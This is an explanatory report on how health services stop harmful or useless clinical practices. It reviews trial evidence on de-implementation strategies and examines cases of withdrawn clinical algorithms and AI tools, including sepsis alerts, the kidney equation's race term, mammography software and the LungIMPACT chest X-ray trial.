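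For image-reading tools, a hospital can get much of this information without asking anyone to complain. Under the AI Diagnostic Fund's rules, staff complete their own reading before they look at the AI's, so every scan has two separate readings. Suppose the software automatically records that the readings differ on 60 of 1,000 scans. Another radiologist can then reread those 60 and count how often the AI was wrong. This would miss scans that both the staff and the AI misread, so the radiologist should also check a random sample of the other 940.

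## What is known about stopping harmful or useless practices?

Health services have often been slow to stop harmful or useless practices, even after a large trial showed harm. Training clinicians and giving them feedback usually reduces unnecessary care modestly, but few trials have measured whether patients were better off. Almost all of this evidence concerns drugs, tests and devices, so applying it to AI tools involves some guesswork.

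Doctors often have reason to abandon practices they have learned. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identified 396 medical reversals, in which a new and better study contradicted the earlier evidence for a practice already in use. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of one journal's articles from 2001 to 2010, in which 27% re-examined an established practice. Of these, 40% found the practice ineffective or harmful. Leading journals may prefer surprising results, so the share is probably lower for medical practices in general.

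### Why stopping is not adoption in reverse

To give up an old test, a clinician has to notice an automatic habit and interrupt it, often while thinking about something else, whereas adopting a new test means remembering to order it. *Conceptualising Four Categories of Behaviours* gives the example of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Some clinicians may prescribe inhaled steroids as soon as they see the diagnosis, without considering whether the patient needs them. New guidance doesn't necessarily break such habits. Until May 2020, the American Urological Association recommended a CT scan for everyone with blood in their urine. It then revised its advice, but this seems to have done little to reduce the number of scans.

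Clinicians may also fear the consequences of stopping a practice. Suppose a hospital stops giving a routine scan to 1,000 low-risk patients. The scan would have found one treatable cancer but led to five needless operations with serious complications. The five patients who avoid an operation will never know it, but the patient whose cancer goes undetected may well find out, and may sue. Norton and Chambers list fear of lawsuits among the barriers to de-implementation. They add that clinicians may be especially reluctant to stop a practice if someone has previously accused them of withholding care.

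Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, may also play a part. *Addressing low-value pharmacological prescribing in primary prevention of CVD* describes how abandoning familiar knowledge can bring discomfort, fear of the unknown and a sense of losing control. These reactions are consistent with loss aversion, but they don't show that it keeps bad practices going.

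Norton and Chambers suggest that some clinicians resist abandoning a harmful treatment because they would have to accept that they have been harming patients. Hospitals may keep an unproven treatment because it brings in revenue or makes them look more innovative than their competitors. Patients may also object, because many people believe that more care is better, and someone who has had a yearly test for a decade may think the doctor is denying them something they need.

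Sometimes the new practice is also more work than the old one. *Unlearning prohibition* discusses a 2023 change in American guidance on HIV. For nearly four decades, clinicians had told women with HIV not to breastfeed. They now have to counsel each woman individually and support her if she chooses to breastfeed. Some of these clinicians may have helped to establish the rule they now have to undo.

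These obstacles vary with the practice and the organisation. Norton and Chambers expect a simple drug or test to be easier to stop than a complex procedure, and some organisations will welcome the chance to save money.

### Four ways to stop

Norton and Chambers' four types of de-implementation suit different problems. The examples are theirs.

| Action | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Stop the practice entirely | Taking a drug off the market |
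| Replace | Stop it and start something better for the same purpose | Starting treatment of acute back pain with physical therapy instead of opioids |
| Reduce | Do it less often or less intensively | Screening every five years instead of every three |
| Restrict | Limit who receives it, who provides it or where | Screening only high-risk patients instead of everyone |

Whether to remove or restrict a practice depends partly on the evidence. Norton and Chambers distinguish practices that good studies have shown to be ineffective from those with contradicted, mixed or no evidence. Removing an untested practice might deprive patients of something useful, so restricting it until it is tested may be more sensible.

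A hospital might need to stop a dangerous practice at once but could phase out another over six months. Stopping a practice can also have side effects. A doctor who orders fewer X-rays might order more MRI scans instead, and a study that counted only X-rays would not detect this.

Health services can also stop useful practices. *So what?*, a 2025 article on the impact of implementation science, reports that almost 40% of evidence-based programmes in US state health departments end when they should continue.

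### Unlearning and substitution

*How the dual process model of human cognition can inform efforts* (Helfrich, Rose and colleagues, 2018) applies a psychological theory to stopping ineffective and harmful practices. According to the theory, people make some decisions quickly and intuitively and others slowly and analytically. To encourage unlearning, which relies on analytical thinking, a hospital might show doctors the evidence against a treatment or data on how often they use it. Substitution works through intuitive thinking, by making a different action the easy choice.

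*Sustainable deimplementation of continuous pulse oximetry monitoring in children hospitalized with bronchiolitis*, a trial protocol, uses this model. Bronchiolitis is a common lung infection in infants, and hospitals often monitor these children's oxygen levels continuously when it isn't necessary. To encourage unlearning, a hospital can present guidelines and give staff feedback on their use of monitors. To encourage substitution, it can build a recommended course of care into the electronic record, so that staff can follow it without recalling the evidence each time.

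The model also includes psychological reactance, the anger and counter-arguments people produce when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. A blunt order to stop a practice could therefore make some clinicians more attached to it. Substitution may avoid this, but if the best alternative is to do nothing, a hospital that looks for a substitute may replace one useless practice with another.

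### Choosing Wisely and the other frameworks

Choosing Wisely campaigns in several countries encourage doctors and patients to avoid unnecessary tests and treatments. In *De-implementing wisely* (2020), Grimshaw and colleagues acknowledge that few large-scale changes followed the campaigns' launch, and propose the Choosing Wisely De-Implementation Framework as a more systematic approach.

*Challenges and Opportunities for Reducing Low-Value Care* summarises five phases for reducing low-value care, meaning care with little or no benefit for the patient. A health service first identifies possible areas of such care and then chooses local priorities. Next, it works out what prevents change and what helps it, and designs a programme to address these factors. It then evaluates the programme rigorously before spreading it.

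Four questions guide the design. The table applies them to a hypothetical ward where patients have daily blood tests whether or not they need them.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who needs to do what differently? | Junior doctors should order a test only if the result could change treatment |
| What are the barriers and enablers? | The order form repeats tests daily by default, and consultants ask for the latest results |
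| What could overcome the barriers? | A new default, and consultants who say openly that they don't expect daily results |
| How will the ward measure the change? | Blood tests per patient per day |

A lecture on unnecessary testing would probably do little on this ward, because the form would go on ordering the tests.

Many other frameworks exist. *A scoping review of de-implementation frameworks and models* (Walsh-Bailey, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) found 27 frameworks in articles published between 1990 and June 2020. They came from health care, public policy and business, and one dealt with obsolete technology. The true number was probably higher, because the review included only frameworks with a diagram.

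Researchers had applied 13 of the 27 frameworks in empirical studies. Only two of these studies were purely quantitative, one of them a randomised trial. A trial that uses a framework does not show that the framework helped unless it compares teams that used it with teams that planned their programme in some other way. Two-thirds of the frameworks depicted a straight line from one factor or step to the next, although an abandoned practice can easily come back. Walsh-Bailey and colleagues advise researchers to build on existing frameworks instead of inventing more.

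### What the trials found

There is far more trial evidence on individual strategies. Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, found 140 randomised trials and combined the results of 69. The table compares each strategy with no intervention. An odds ratio below 1 means patients received less of the unnecessary care. Audit and feedback means measuring what clinicians do and showing them the results.

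| Strategy | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | Low |
| Educating clinicians, with decision support | 4 | 0.77 (0.34 to 1.77) | Very low |
| Educating clinicians, with audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | Moderate |
| Educating patients | 4 | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | Low |
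| Educating patients and clinicians | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | Low |
| Educating both, with decision support | 3 | 0.61 (0.36 to 1.04) | Low |
| Educating both, with audit and feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | Low |

The best-supported strategy is to both educate clinicians and give them feedback. If 30 of every 100 patients would otherwise receive an unnecessary treatment, an odds ratio of 0.73 means that about 24 still would. That is worthwhile for antibiotics but would be a poor result for a treatment that nobody should receive.

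A clinic that tried the same strategy might also get a very different result. Raudasoja and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.30, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. In the example, 15 to 36 patients could end up with the treatment. The prediction intervals for the other strategies also included the possibility of no effect.

More intensive education and feedback programmes worked better than lighter ones (odds ratio 0.59 versus 0.82). Adding patient education may also help, but the evidence for this is of low certainty.

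The trials found little sign that these programmes led clinicians to withhold care that patients needed. Of the 17 trials that measured appropriate care, 16 found no effect or an increase. None of the 14 trials that reported health outcomes found harm. But half of those 14 measured only repeat consultations or emergency visits, and the median follow-up across all 140 trials was 287 days, which is too short to show whether many of the changes lasted.

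More than half of the trials aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing. Some patients need antibiotics, so doctors in those trials had to prescribe them more selectively. The results may be a poor guide to ending a practice for everyone. The review also left out hospital care.

In *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices*, Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues (2024) looked at hospitals as well, drawing on 46 systematic reviews. They excluded another 54 reviews because confidence in the results was critically low. Programmes to reduce antibiotic and opioid use were generally effective, but results for laboratory tests and scans were less consistent. Changes to infrastructure and workflow, such as redesigning how staff order a test, were among the most promising strategies.

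This fits Helfrich and colleagues' idea of substitution, but the evidence is weaker than it may sound. Kien and colleagues had to group strategies broadly because the original descriptions were often vague. They found consistent reductions when programmes adapted their methods to the local context, whereas Raudasoja and colleagues found the benefit of tailoring very uncertain. Software is a common way to change workflow, and *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found 50 primary care studies of alerts, order forms, templates and communication tools. In Raudasoja and colleagues' analysis, however, the result for clinician education with decision support was compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in unnecessary care.

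### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose. In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer surgical intensive care patients died when staff used insulin to keep their glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, a practice known as tight glucose control. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations then pushed for early adoption in both surgical and medical units. The Leuven researchers could not reproduce the result in their own medical unit in 2006.

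The NICE-SUGAR trial, published as *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), randomised 6,104 patients to tight glucose control or to a looser target of 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group, which is one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose) occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

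*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) analysed 353,464 admissions to 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had glucose in the tight range on their first day. That share then grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter, a rate that would have brought it to about 28% by the time of NICE-SUGAR. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change.

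However, the rate of hypoglycaemia fell by 22.4% in relative terms immediately after the trial. Doctors may have become more careful with insulin without abandoning the target. The measure of tight control was also imprecise, because Niven and colleagues used each patient's most extreme glucose reading on the first day, and some patients have normal glucose without any insulin. Such patients probably account for much of the 17.2% at the start. Still, if many units had given up tight control, the share should have fallen.

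Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR*, found that none of 49 units had practised tight glucose control before or after the trial, so they had almost nothing to stop. In seven Dutch units, by contrast, glucose control loosened. *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) found that changes were more frequent after a unit had revised its own guidelines than after the trial. This suggests that a local rule may influence staff more than a journal article does, although some changes did not coincide with new local rules.

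Asking units what they do would have been misleading. Kaukonen and colleagues cite a German study in which 65% of units thought they practised tight glucose control in patients with sepsis, but only 6% of patients had glucose in the tight range. In an earlier survey in Australia and New Zealand, 41% of units said they used it for at least some patients, yet average glucose levels suggested that most did not. A unit could just as easily believe, wrongly, that it had stopped a practice.

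More recent evidence suggests that tight control is less deadly than it appeared in 2009. In 2024, Adigbli, Li and colleagues combined data on about 14,000 patients and found almost the same death rate with tight control (27.3%) as with conventional control (26.8%). But tight control more than tripled the risk of severe hypoglycaemia, and no subgroup of patients benefited. Hospitals that stopped tight control in 2009 were therefore right, even though the first estimate of the harm was probably too high.

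Publishing a trial was evidently not enough to change American practice. For his thesis, *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (2015), Niven reviewed 109 publications on abandoning practices and found that waiting for published research to spread was the most common approach and the least successful.

### Can a champion lead a removal?

*So what?* reports early evidence that stopping an established practice, or de-implementation, needs active effort and local champions. Most research on champions is about introducing new practices. The person who introduced a practice may be the last to give it up, so Royer's exit champion would be someone else. The Canadian study of urinary catheters in a children's intensive care unit is one of the few clinical studies of a champion who tried to cut back a practice.

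Zavalkoff, Korah and Quach (2015), in *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion Is Associated with a Reduction*, describe a 12-bed unit in Montreal that used urinary catheters more than almost any comparable unit. These catheters can cause infections, so staff should remove them as soon as children no longer need them. In April 2010, the hospital hired a doctor who was also a quality improvement officer, and she chose to work on reducing catheter use. She led the creation of a policy of discussing catheters daily, displayed charts of their use, and raised the subject at meetings.

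She later took two periods of maternity leave. Zavalkoff and colleagues compared catheter use while she was there with use during her leave and in the year before she arrived. Children had a catheter on 39% of patient-days when she was present and 44% when she was not. After the researchers adjusted for changes over time, the odds ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.90). The rate of catheter infections did not change, but only 52 infections occurred in more than four years, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

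The yearly figures make the champion's effect less certain.

| Year beginning in April | Patient-days with a catheter, champion present | Patient-days with a catheter, champion absent |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 44% |
| 2010 | 52% | 50% |
| 2011 | 33% | – |
| 2012 | 38% | 38% |
| 2013 (first 12 weeks) | 34% | – |

In the two years when she was present only part of the time, catheter use was no lower while she was there. The overall difference comes mainly from the sharp fall between 2010 and 2011. Something else may have changed then, or her policy may have taken a year to work. The published totals for 2010 and 2012 don't quite match these figures, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

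Zavalkoff and colleagues concluded that the improvement did not last when the champion was away. However, the table shows that catheter use was 50% during her first leave and 38% during her second, so her colleagues may have adopted the new routine by then.

The study by Zavalkoff and colleagues had some strengths. It used routine surveillance records, and the author who worked as a doctor in the unit did not collect or analyse the data. Use of central venous catheters, which the champion did not target, rose while she was present, so it is less likely that urinary catheter use fell simply because the children were less ill. But the analysis appears to have treated each patient-day as independent, although a child who has a catheter on Monday will often still have it on Tuesday. The confidence interval is therefore probably too narrow.

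Zavalkoff and colleagues compared periods with and without the champion. Niven and colleagues studied glucose control using an interrupted time series, in which researchers take measurements at regular intervals before and after a change and check whether the level or the trend shifted when the change happened. Suppose catheter use in a unit falls steadily by one percentage point a month, from 60% to 37% over two years, and a champion arrives after the first 12 months. Average use is 54.5% in the first year and 42.5% in the second, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the champion had reduced use by 12 points. An interrupted time series would show that the earlier trend had continued.

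At a single site, this method can show that use changed when the champion arrived, and by how much. It cannot separate her effect from that of a policy introduced in the same month, or show that another doctor would have the same effect in another hospital. A comparison unit without a champion would help rule out causes that affected both units. Comparing use when the champion is present and when she is away is also useful, especially if the timing of her absence is unrelated to the unit's performance, as with maternity leave. But if her colleagues keep up the new practice while she is away, this comparison will make a successful champion look ineffective.

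## What happened when clinical algorithms were withdrawn?

Hospitals have withdrawn clinical algorithms because their alerts overwhelmed staff, they brought no measurable benefit, they were no longer needed, or their supplier failed. It is much harder to find a published case in which a hospital measured a live AI model's accuracy, found the model dangerous and removed it. The clearest case of an algorithm withdrawn to prevent harm is a kidney formula, which is not AI.

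| Tool | Trigger | Who decided | Speed | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, University of Michigan | Nurses reported too many alerts | Not reported | Within four weeks of the first COVID-19 admission | Michigan later helped to test a new version |
| Model predicting busy days, UW Health | Higher daily staffing made it unnecessary | Hospital, under its AI committee | Gradual | No replacement needed |
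| Race term in the US kidney equation | Risk of delayed care for Black patients | Two national kidney organisations | 12 years after the equation appeared | New equation, corrected transplant waiting times |
| Older mammography software, US | Studies found no benefit | Medicare, which ended extra payments | 11 years after a large negative study | Newer AI readers arrived |
| Colonoscopy AI, Stanford | Local trial found no benefit | Endoscopy unit | Three-month trial | Unit returned the devices |
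| Patient navigator, Baptist Health South Florida | Few users, unsuitable advice | Health system | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chest AI, one NHS trust | Supplier went bankrupt | Forced on the trust | Not reported | Trust stopped using the tool |

### Too many sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first Epic sepsis model after nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked this report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They compared alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, in the third week before and the third week after each system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

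This does not prove that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, not for COVID-19.

Michigan paused the model after nurses complained about its alerts. The model also missed two-thirds of Michigan's sepsis cases, a more serious fault, but this did not cause the pause because missed cases produced no alerts for nurses to complain about.

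Wong and colleagues do not report who ordered the pause or how staff looked for sepsis while the alerts were off. Michigan later took part in the study reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, so it did not give up on sepsis prediction altogether.

### Tools that were no longer needed

UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, has a committee that oversees clinical AI tools from proposal to retirement. It appoints a sub-committee for each tool, which continues to meet after launch. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports that, under this process, UW Health had by then deployed ten tools, retired two and rejected one before use.

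Neither retirement was a response to a failure. Liao and colleagues define retirement as removing a tool that is no longer necessary, and distinguish it from removing one because of errors or poor performance. Their example is a model that predicted busy days in an emergency department so managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its daily staffing, which made both the extra shift and the model redundant.

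The retirements show that somebody was still asking whether each tool was useful, which many hospitals may neglect. Liao and colleagues regard them as proof that monitoring works, but a manager could notice that a shift no longer existed without checking the model's accuracy. UW Health's replacement of working models with more accurate ones is better evidence, because it had to measure the accuracy of both. The committee may also be unaware of some AI, especially when a supplier has built it into a larger product.

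### A formula that disadvantaged Black patients

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation widely used by American laboratories from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

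The multiplier could delay treatment. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the laboratory recorded that patient as Black, the multiplier raised the estimate to 20.9 and the patient had to wait. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology.

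Some hospitals began dropping the multiplier on their own in 2017. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new national equation without it. Researchers had fitted this equation from scratch instead of deleting the multiplier from the old one. Without the multiplier, the old equation would have underestimated kidney function in Black patients by a median of 7.1 units. The new equation underestimates it by 3.6 units and overestimates it in other patients by 3.9.

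The American transplant network went further and had hospitals correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit for lost time. None of the AI withdrawals described here involved a comparable search for patients already affected by the tool. The search was easier for the kidney equation because anyone could read the formula and recalculate an old result. A hospital could recalculate an AI model's old results only if it had kept the inputs and the exact version of the model.

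### Mammography software that spread before the evidence

American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at again. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, soon began paying extra for it, and by 2008 clinics were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

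Studies of everyday use came later. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a clear increase in cancers found. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. Neither study was randomised, but both were large and reached similar conclusions.

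Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018. The payments had given clinics a reason to buy it whether or not it helped patients, and ending them did not require clinics to stop using it.

The evidence for current AI readers is much better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomised almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and most low-risk mammograms needed only one radiologist. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

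Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. So the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the trial did not show that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

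Results depend on what the AI is allowed to do. In another recent trial, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms that no human read. Cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but the number of women called back for further tests rose by 14.8%. MASAI provides little evidence about clinics where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, because two radiologists read each one in its comparison group.

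### Cost, poor fit and supplier failure

In *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, American executives gave mostly practical reasons for dropping AI tools. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because it was far harder to install than the supplier had suggested. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced a commercial tool for improving clinical documentation with one it built itself because of security and privacy concerns. Mahaska Health in Iowa abandoned separate AI pilots that its main records supplier was likely to make redundant.

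Baptist Health South Florida's withdrawal of its AI navigator came closest to a withdrawal for safety. The tool was meant to direct patients to the right kind of care, but fewer than 100 patients a month used it. Nine times out of ten, it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who could have gone somewhere more appropriate. That advice could have wasted patients' time and money, although nobody reported an injury. An executive there mentioned both problems together, so it is unclear whether the health system would have dropped a popular tool that gave the same advice.

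John Muir Health in California kept some pilots despite problems such as poor adoption and weaker results than projected. Its chief medical information officer said suppliers were improving the products in response to feedback. The decision may prove sensible, but the same explanation would also fit escalation of commitment, and only a deadline or a target would help distinguish the two.

A hospital may also lose a tool it wants to keep. Nuffield Trust's interview with the evaluators of England's AI Diagnostic Fund describes an NHS trust that had to stop using its chest AI when the supplier went bankrupt. The evaluators did not suggest that the software was inaccurate. A trust in this position no longer has the usual reasons to delay withdrawal, but it may also be unable to choose a convenient date or get the supplier's help with old data.

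### A trial with a return date

In 2022, Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit tried an AI device that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) report in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* that doctors were very enthusiastic about trying it and used it in 97.2% of eligible procedures.

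The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 41.8% before the trial and 40.1% during it. Ladabaum and colleagues also compared this change with the change at five other Stanford sites without the device, which helps to rule out causes that affected all six sites. They found no significant effect (odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56).

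The unit had returned the devices before anyone analysed the results, so nobody had to argue for removing a tool that colleagues were using every day. Instead, its supporters would have had to make a case for buying it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, confirms that these findings led her unit at Stanford not to continue with the system, though doctors there were still discussing it.

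Stanford may have rejected a useful tool. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised rollout at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. After adjustment, doctors with AI were 22% more likely to find an adenoma. Stanford's three-month trial was too small to rule out a benefit of that size, which falls well within its confidence interval.

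### Why published cases give a flattering picture

Michigan, UW Health and Stanford are academic centres with staff who can analyse a tool's performance. Stanford already tracked its doctors' detection rates, so it could evaluate the device with little extra work. Small, rural and independent hospitals test their models less often, according to the national survey of American hospitals, so they are less likely to discover a reason to withdraw one.

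Suppose 100 hospitals use the same faulty model and only 20 of them check it. Fifteen of those 20 withdraw it, and three of the 15 publish what happened. Readers of those accounts would learn about prompt and orderly withdrawals, but not about the 85 hospitals still using the model.

Hospitals also have reasons not to disclose that a tool caused harm, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The executives who spoke to Becker's Hospital Review could choose which examples to share, and a cancelled billing contract is less embarrassing than a missed diagnosis. The small number of published reports of tools withdrawn for harm is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare.

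### LungIMPACT: a negative trial

England is expanding the use of AI to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue, although this did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis in a large trial. The trial, LungIMPACT, analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). On randomly chosen days, the software notified staff of abnormal scans so that they could read them first. On the other days it sent no notification, but staff could still see its findings when they reported the scan.

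| Median time from X-ray to | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Saving 13 hours on reporting made little difference because patients then had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. Under national guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. Only 477 scans met that limit, 241 in the prioritised group and 236 in the other.

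Woznitza and colleagues consider the result conclusive, but the trial included only 558 patients with lung cancer. The ratio of average times to diagnosis was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.16. Relative to 46 days, that interval is compatible with anything from a diagnosis about eight days faster to one about seven days slower. The result for CT scans is more precise, although many of those scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. When the researchers counted only CT scans within 14 days, the median time was eight days in both groups.

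The trial could not show whether having AI is better than not having it, because both groups had it, but some of its other findings are relevant. Among the 558 patients with cancer, 53 had X-rays that the AI had marked as abnormal but the human report had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had marked as abnormal. Closer attention to the AI might have helped some of the 53. However, the researchers counted an X-ray as abnormal if the AI had marked anything, such as an enlarged heart, so it had not necessarily detected the cancer. They knew of only a few definite human errors.

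The AI and the human report differed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. According to the detailed results, experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. Most of these were incidental findings for a GP to follow up. The published summary gives a figure of 6,750, but this includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The experts also rejected 11,284 of the cloudy areas that the AI had marked. Staff said they could dismiss most false findings quickly.

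### England's rollout continues

NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* reports that the fund covers 64 trusts, two fewer than the evaluators counted. The LungIMPACT results appeared in March 2026. That June, ministers committed another £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. Half of the trusts already had them. The announcement calls the technology "proven" and does not mention LungIMPACT.

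The government's main evidence is that the time to analyse scans fell from eight days to four for the most complex cases. In Civil Service World, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics gave the same figures for abnormal X-rays and said that the average for all X-rays had fallen from five days to four. These figures compare the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and the fund's evaluators found that reporting had begun to speed up at some sites before launch. The figures measure the one step that LungIMPACT found AI can shorten. The government also claims that AI has helped more than four million patients get a faster diagnosis or all-clear, but showing this would require a comparison with similar patients whose care did not involve AI.

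There are still reasonable arguments for continuing to use the tools. Reports took only about two days in LungIMPACT even without prioritisation, so a trust with an eight-day queue may have more to gain. A quicker all-clear can spare a patient several days of worry, even if it changes nothing else. Nuffield Trust's interview also mentions better outcomes at trusts without major shortages of CT capacity, which suggests that prioritisation could help where patients can get a CT scan promptly. The tools can also provide a second check on a human reading, a use that LungIMPACT did not compare with unaided reading.

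There is a case for stopping. Woznitza and colleagues, who ran the trial, conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for GP-requested X-rays, because it adds cost and complexity without helping patients. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, has found too little evidence to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays. The money might also do more good elsewhere. In an earlier trial by some of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the trial included only 49 people with cancer.

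Trusts have options besides keeping the software as it is or removing it. Those that already report within two days have good reason to switch off prioritisation unless they can also offer faster CT scans. In a statement from UCLH, the London trust that led LungIMPACT, the researchers call for an AI alert to trigger the CT booking, clinical review and specialist referral before the patient leaves the department. Cancer Research UK welcomed the government's investment but made a similar point about staff, capacity and well-designed pathways. It is harder to decide whether to extend the second-reader function to every trust, because the trial that would settle its value has not yet been done in the NHS.

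### Can clinicians still manage without the tool?

Withdrawing a tool is safe only if clinicians can do the work without it. Deskilling, the loss of that ability after a period of working with a tool, could make a hospital reluctant to remove even a poor model and could harm patients when a supplier fails without warning.

The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), summarised by Zhou, of four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. Doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.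 The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether later patients were chosen at random to have a colonoscopy without AI. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients' sex probably does not explain the fall, because the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

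Doctors may also have been busier after AI was introduced. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that they performed 734 procedures with AI in that period. Adding the 648 without AI gives 1,382, compared with 795 in the earlier period. If those totals reflect the real workload, hurry could explain some of the fall in detection. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors' skills had declined too much for AI to make up for it, or something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common.

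The effect on patients is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, far too few for a meaningful comparison.

Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline over that time. But doctors may have improved through ordinary practice during those three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

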